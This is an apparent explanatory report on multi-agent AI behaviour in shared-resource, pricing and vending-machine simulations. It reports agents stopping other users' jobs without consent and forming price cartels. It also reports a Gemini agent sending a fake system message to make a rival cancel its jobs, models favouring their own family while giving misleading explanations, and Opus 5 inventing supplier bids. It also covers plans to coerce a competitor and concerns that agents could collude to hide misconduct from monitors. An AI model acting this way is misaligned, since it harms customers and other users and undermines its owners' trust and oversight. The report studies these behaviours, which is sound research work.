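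Some agents also used force. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did this about once every two episodes, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. Taking over resources may therefore help a group that has no agreed priorities, although it harms the users whose jobs are stopped.

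Claude teams also did better with a leader, even one that could only give advice. When Paliskara and colleagues told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight agents outperformed a single agent. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. These agents seem to have needed shared priorities and procedures more than punishment. Those may not be enough when ignoring the priorities would benefit an agent's user.

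Similar agents can also make competition worse by all trying the same thing. In another of Anthropic's trials, agents competed to get jobs into a queue with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they began submitting requests automatically up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents defected together. An agent gains most by defecting while its partner still cooperates, but a copy of that agent is likely to defect at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and many will run on other companies' models.

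### What peace among sellers costs customers

In the pricing game, sellers readily cooperated with each other. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. Since sellers colluded even without a private channel, banning messages between agents would not be enough to protect customers.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether sellers still collude when they run on different companies' models. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and each product cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33, and a cartel would have charged 2.05. Lee used each company's cheapest model and ran every combination 20 times. In the table, 0% is the competitive outcome and 100% is the cartel outcome for profits, and the scale is reversed for customers.

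| The four sellers | Share of the cartel's extra profit | Share of competition's benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 72% | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 76% |
| Four GPT | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 32% |
| One of each | 2% | 94% |

High prices can hurt customers without benefiting sellers. GPT sellers lost sales because their prices drifted above what a cartel would charge. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed fixed at 3, which was also high enough to hurt the sellers, yet the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

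Fear of retaliation does not fully explain the high prices. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. In theory, the prospect of a lasting price war could deter the seller. In the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers answered about half of new undercuts by cutting their own prices. After that, they answered only about a fifth, and they seldom changed their prices at all. The high prices may therefore have rested partly on inertia, which is neither trust nor coercion.

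This inertia rewarded sellers that set slightly lower prices. Gemini charged six cents more on average than DeepSeek when they shared a market, and earned less. A regulator looking for the seller that led prices upward would find one that gained less than its rivals.

Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. Sellers in mixed markets captured an average of 31% of the cartel's extra profit, compared with 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly more competitive. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents, such as in how patient they were, weakened collusion, but differences in model size alone had little effect.

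How agents compete also depends on the information they receive. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price each round after seeing their rivals' past prices could keep prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only occasionally, from summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators need to examine an agent's model, its instructions and how a company deploys it.

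Collusion can also break down when one agent betrays the others. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a simulated vending-machine market run by the testing company Andon Labs. The model GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two competitors to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Each drink cost Sol $1.50, so it gave up less than 2% of its profit per drink for the chance to take most of the sales. Sol's customers paid a cent less per drink, and could save more if the undercutting started a price war.

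Working together can harm outsiders in other ways too. In a separate study, Anthropic had agents with a common goal form a simulated consultancy and a software team. The groups' solutions were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's.

### Favouring one's own model family

Conflicts may unfold differently if agents treat some rivals better than others. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether models behave as if they care about other models' welfare. They tested five models in seven settings, including one where another agent could run jobs only if the model delayed its own. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved this way 38% of the time, and the other models 27–32%.

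Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured models from their own families, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse than models from other families. In one setting, Claude gave resources to a GPT model labelled as Claude 51% of the time, but to a Claude model labelled as GPT only 15% of the time. Only the label, not the actual model, had a clear effect. Claude usually said that it gave resources for efficiency and refused in order to focus on its own task, and an owner who read only these explanations would miss the bias.

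This is a poor basis for trust between rivals, because an agent could gain favour by using a false label. Claude also helped much more when another agent expressed great distress, which is easy to fake. Some agents tried deception. A Gemini agent that wanted space in the job queue sent another agent a fake system message saying the simulation had ended and telling it to cancel its jobs. Recipients generally recognised such messages as fake.

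Favouritism could also harm people. If a lender's agent offers better terms to Claude agents than to GPT agents, customers who use GPT get worse loans. A bigger danger is that a model asked to monitor a related model might overlook misconduct. Cassel and colleagues did not establish a link between favouritism and such collusion. Claude showed bias in five of the seven settings, but the bias did not reappear when the conversation-monitoring test was repeated.

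### How training changes behaviour in a conflict

How developers train agents together may influence what the agents do when their goals conflict. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects that agents trained to always share a goal will defer to each other, which helps them coordinate but also makes large-scale collusion more likely. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions to a joint task have reason to exaggerate what they did and to hide their work so that others cannot take credit for it. Training agents to compete may teach them to exploit rivals and seek power over them. These are mostly predictions, since companies publish little about how they train agents together.

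The best evidence comes from Claude models that Anthropic trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. In Andon Labs' market, they lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the training out for Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. The testers found no cases of the deception or power-seeking they had seen before.

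Opus 4.8 also did worse in the test, where the goal is to end up with as much money as possible. Owners who choose agents by profit may therefore prefer more ruthless ones. Later models did not continue the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, which is closer to coercion than to collusion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers.

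Developers cannot solve the problem simply by making agents more cooperative or more independent. An agent that readily adopts its peers' goals is easier to draw into collusion, while one that resists their influence may hold to its own goal so firmly that it escalates a conflict or resists correction by people. Anderson doubts that another AI model could solve this by monitoring agents and penalizing bad behaviour during training. As long as exploiting others earns more reward, agents have reason to learn to do it where the monitor will not notice, or to collude in hiding it.
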